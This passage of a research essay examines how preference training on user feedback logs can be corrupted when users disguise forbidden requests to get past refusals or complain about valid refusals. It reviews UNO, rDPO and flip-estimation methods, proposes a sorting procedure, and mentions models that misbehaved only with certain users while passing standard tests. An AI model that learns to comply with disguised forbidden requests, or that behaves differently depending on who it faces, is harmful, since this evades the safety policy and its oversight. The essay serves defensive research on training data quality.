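Before rewriting an answer, a developer can check whether the complaint would matter to anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to filter the feedback and kept about half of it. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's decisions and marked 86.1 percent as correct and 7.3 percent as incorrect. The rest concerned subjects the reviewer didn't know well enough to judge. The reviewer could see the model's reasoning, which may have made its decisions more persuasive.

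A complaint about a valid refusal could pass this filter, because everyone who asks a forbidden question might want an answer. A request to finish the canal report could also pass, even though the model couldn't have sent the whole report in one message.

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turned complaints into explicit rules. If a user found a news report about an academic paper too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the real-world impact. A model rewrote the answer to follow the rules, and the two versions formed a preference pair.

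The system, called UNO, then grouped similar requests and had the model predict the rules without the feedback. When the predictions were close to the real rules, UNO trained an add-on that answered such requests directly. When they were far off, the feedback could be either valuable new knowledge or noise, and the model could not distinguish the two. For those groups, UNO trained a critic that suggested changes to a draft, so doubtful feedback affected the answer less directly.

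In one test with simulated users, UNO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 74.4 to 77.1, while ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs lowered it to 70.4. UNO also did better than the alternatives on a set of real conversations, so using feedback cautiously can improve a model even when training on it directly makes the model worse.

Wang and colleagues assume, however, that noise is random and rarely matches what the model would predict. Workarounds don't fit this assumption, because a model can easily predict that a user who has just been refused wants an answer. UNO could therefore treat complaints about valid refusals as safe to learn from directly. It also discards conversations without a follow-up from the user, which would include those of people who left after a refusal.

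### Why the noise-corrected formula fails

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the training formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability, ε, of being flipped, and that ε is below one half. DPO's loss measures how badly the model's ranking fits a label. Their method, rDPO, replaces it with:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

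If a fifth of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed one. A flipped label then pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than under ordinary DPO, but correct labels also push harder and outnumber the flipped ones. The errors therefore cancel on average, and the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

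rDPO works well when its assumption about label noise holds. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the preference labels at random, then trained a model to write positive film reviews. The model's reviews scored 0.99 for positive sentiment with rDPO and 0.88 with DPO. With clean labels, DPO also scored 0.99.

For a given pair of responses, the formula has a simple effect. If a share q of the labels prefers the refusal, the model learns as if the share were:

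(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The earlier example, in which 80 percent of careful judges preferred a valid refusal, shows what this does to workarounds.

| Source of the errors | Recorded share for the refusal | Flip rate in the formula | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label in five flipped at random | 68% | 20% | 80% |
| Half the users always prefer compliance | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Half the users always prefer compliance | 40% | 40% | 0% |

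The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, so it recovers the true share when labels are flipped at random. It makes the error worse when the wrong labels come from users who always prefer compliance, because those errors all go one way. These users reverse half of the labels that should have favoured the refusal and none of those that should have favoured compliance, so 40 percent of all the labels are wrong. If the developer enters exactly 40 percent as the error rate, the model learns that nobody prefers the refusal.

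Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to the fixed flip rate in *When Human Preferences Flip*, arguing that mistakes depend on what people are judging. Their method estimates a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length. It ignores the label when that probability is one half and reverses the label when the probability is higher.

They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model after flipping 40 percent of the labels, with flips that depended on such features. The model ranked 70.8 percent of clean test pairs correctly with their method, 51.9 percent with DPO and 47.7 percent with rDPO. But they simulated the flips with the same type of formula that the method uses to estimate them, so real errors would probably be harder to correct.

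A developer could add "this rating followed a refusal" to the features, but still couldn't tell from the labels alone how many were wrong. If 40 percent of labels favour a refusal, perhaps 40 percent of careful judges would agree and no labels are flipped, or perhaps 80 percent would agree and two-thirds of the labels are flipped (0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.4). Xu and colleagues' proof that their estimates converge assumes a model that already predicts true preferences accurately. To find out how many labels are wrong, someone has to check the refusals against the policy.

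### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below combines parts of these methods with the earlier distinctions between kinds of limit, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The product would first record each constraint with the turn in which it occurred, using a classifier to find refusals. The developer would then sort the feedback that followed a constraint into four cases.

| What the user was dealing with | Example | What to do with the feedback |
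|---|---|---|
| A mistaken refusal | The nurse asks again as a novelist | Keep a thumbs-down on the refusal, and pair her original question with an answer that has no novel in it |
| A valid refusal | Someone disguises a forbidden request | Label the refusal and the later answer by policy, whatever rating the user gave |
| A product limit | A length cap splits a report | Send the complaint to the product's designers, and compare only responses that faced the same limit |
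| The feedback form | Someone clicks the left-hand answer to dismiss a question | Drop the label and count how many were dropped |

People would have to decide whether each refusal was valid, because an automatic judge might share the users' bias or miss the value of a correction. This may be feasible, since checking the 2,500 refusal labels in the earlier invented dataset would take about 83 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers would need to see the whole conversation, or they might not notice that a request was disguised. Meta's annotators already mark false refusals in a similar way.

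Valid refusals should stay in the training data with a good label, because discarding them could backfire, as discarding broken tool calls did for Cursor. Users' ratings can still help choose between two refusals that both follow the policy, for example if one is less condescending. Complaints about valid refusals should also reach the people who write the policy, since the users may be right that it is too strict.

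Next, the developer would limit each user's influence. If one person gives 20 ratings and 20 other people give one each, the first person supplies half the labels. If each user's labels are weighted to add up to one, that person's share falls to about 5 percent. Unlike removing a user, this keeps some of the nurse's feedback even if she complains often. But it wouldn't help against a habit that thousands of people share, and someone with several accounts could get around it.

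Finally, the developer would test valid refusals and over-refusals separately. A single combined score can hide a large shift toward complying or refusing, because a model can avoid over-refusals by complying with everything, or avoid forbidden answers by refusing everything. The tests should include disguised requests like those in the logs, because Williams and colleagues' models behaved badly only with certain users and still passed standard tests.

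The sorting step is the weakest part of the procedure, because a workaround the detector misses would keep its original label. Checking a random sample of unflagged ratings would give some idea of how many it misses.

### The canal report again

Under this procedure, the developer would see from the log of the canal conversation that the length cap had cut off the first three answers, and so wouldn't read the user's three "continue" messages as complaints about the model. The developer would count her thumbs-up once, as a rating of the four pieces together, instead of as praise for the fourth piece.

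Joining the pieces and training the model to give the full report in one answer would make sense if the company were about to remove the cap. While the cap remains, the model would learn to write 6,000 words in a product that cuts it off after 1,500. A better response under the cap might be to stop at the end of a section and offer to continue, but the user's rating doesn't show whether she would have liked that. The joined text also isn't quite what she approved, because she smoothed the transitions in her word processor.

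The developer should therefore leave this rating out of training for now and tell the designers that a satisfied user had to ask for the rest three times. If the company later raises the cap, the joined report could become a fine-tuning example once someone has fixed the transitions.

### Testing the procedure

The basic test would train three copies of the same model with the same settings. One would be trained on the raw feedback, another on feedback treated by the procedure, and the third on the raw feedback with as many labels removed at random as the procedure dropped. Without the third copy, a change in the treated model might be due only to the smaller amount of data. The random removal should also drop as many labels about refusals as the procedure did, or the treated model might differ simply because it was trained on fewer of them.

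The procedure also changes some labels, which adds the policy checkers' judgement to the data. A fourth copy, trained with the suspicious labels deleted and none corrected, would show how much of the benefit came from removal alone. Each version should be trained several times from different random starting points, since two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

People who know the policy but not which model wrote each answer would then grade the answers. The test would need four sets of prompts: forbidden requests, including disguised ones; permitted requests that sound risky; tasks that run into a product limit; and ordinary requests. If contaminated labels do harm, the raw and thinned models should give more forbidden answers than the treated one, or more often act as if a product limit didn't exist. The treated model should also refuse no more of the permitted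 requests than the other two do.

If the models trained on raw and treated feedback behaved alike, the contamination might be harmless, or the procedure might have missed it. To find out which, the researchers could add a known number of workaround labels to the raw feedback and repeat the experiment. If the added labels changed the raw model but not the treated one, the procedure would have worked on that kind of contamination. If they changed neither model, then probably either that amount of contamination is too small to matter or the test is too weak to detect its effect.

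Each model would also need to answer about 8,500 prompts in the relevant set for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the 1.4 percentage points in Meta's safety results. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the analysis compared the models prompt by prompt.
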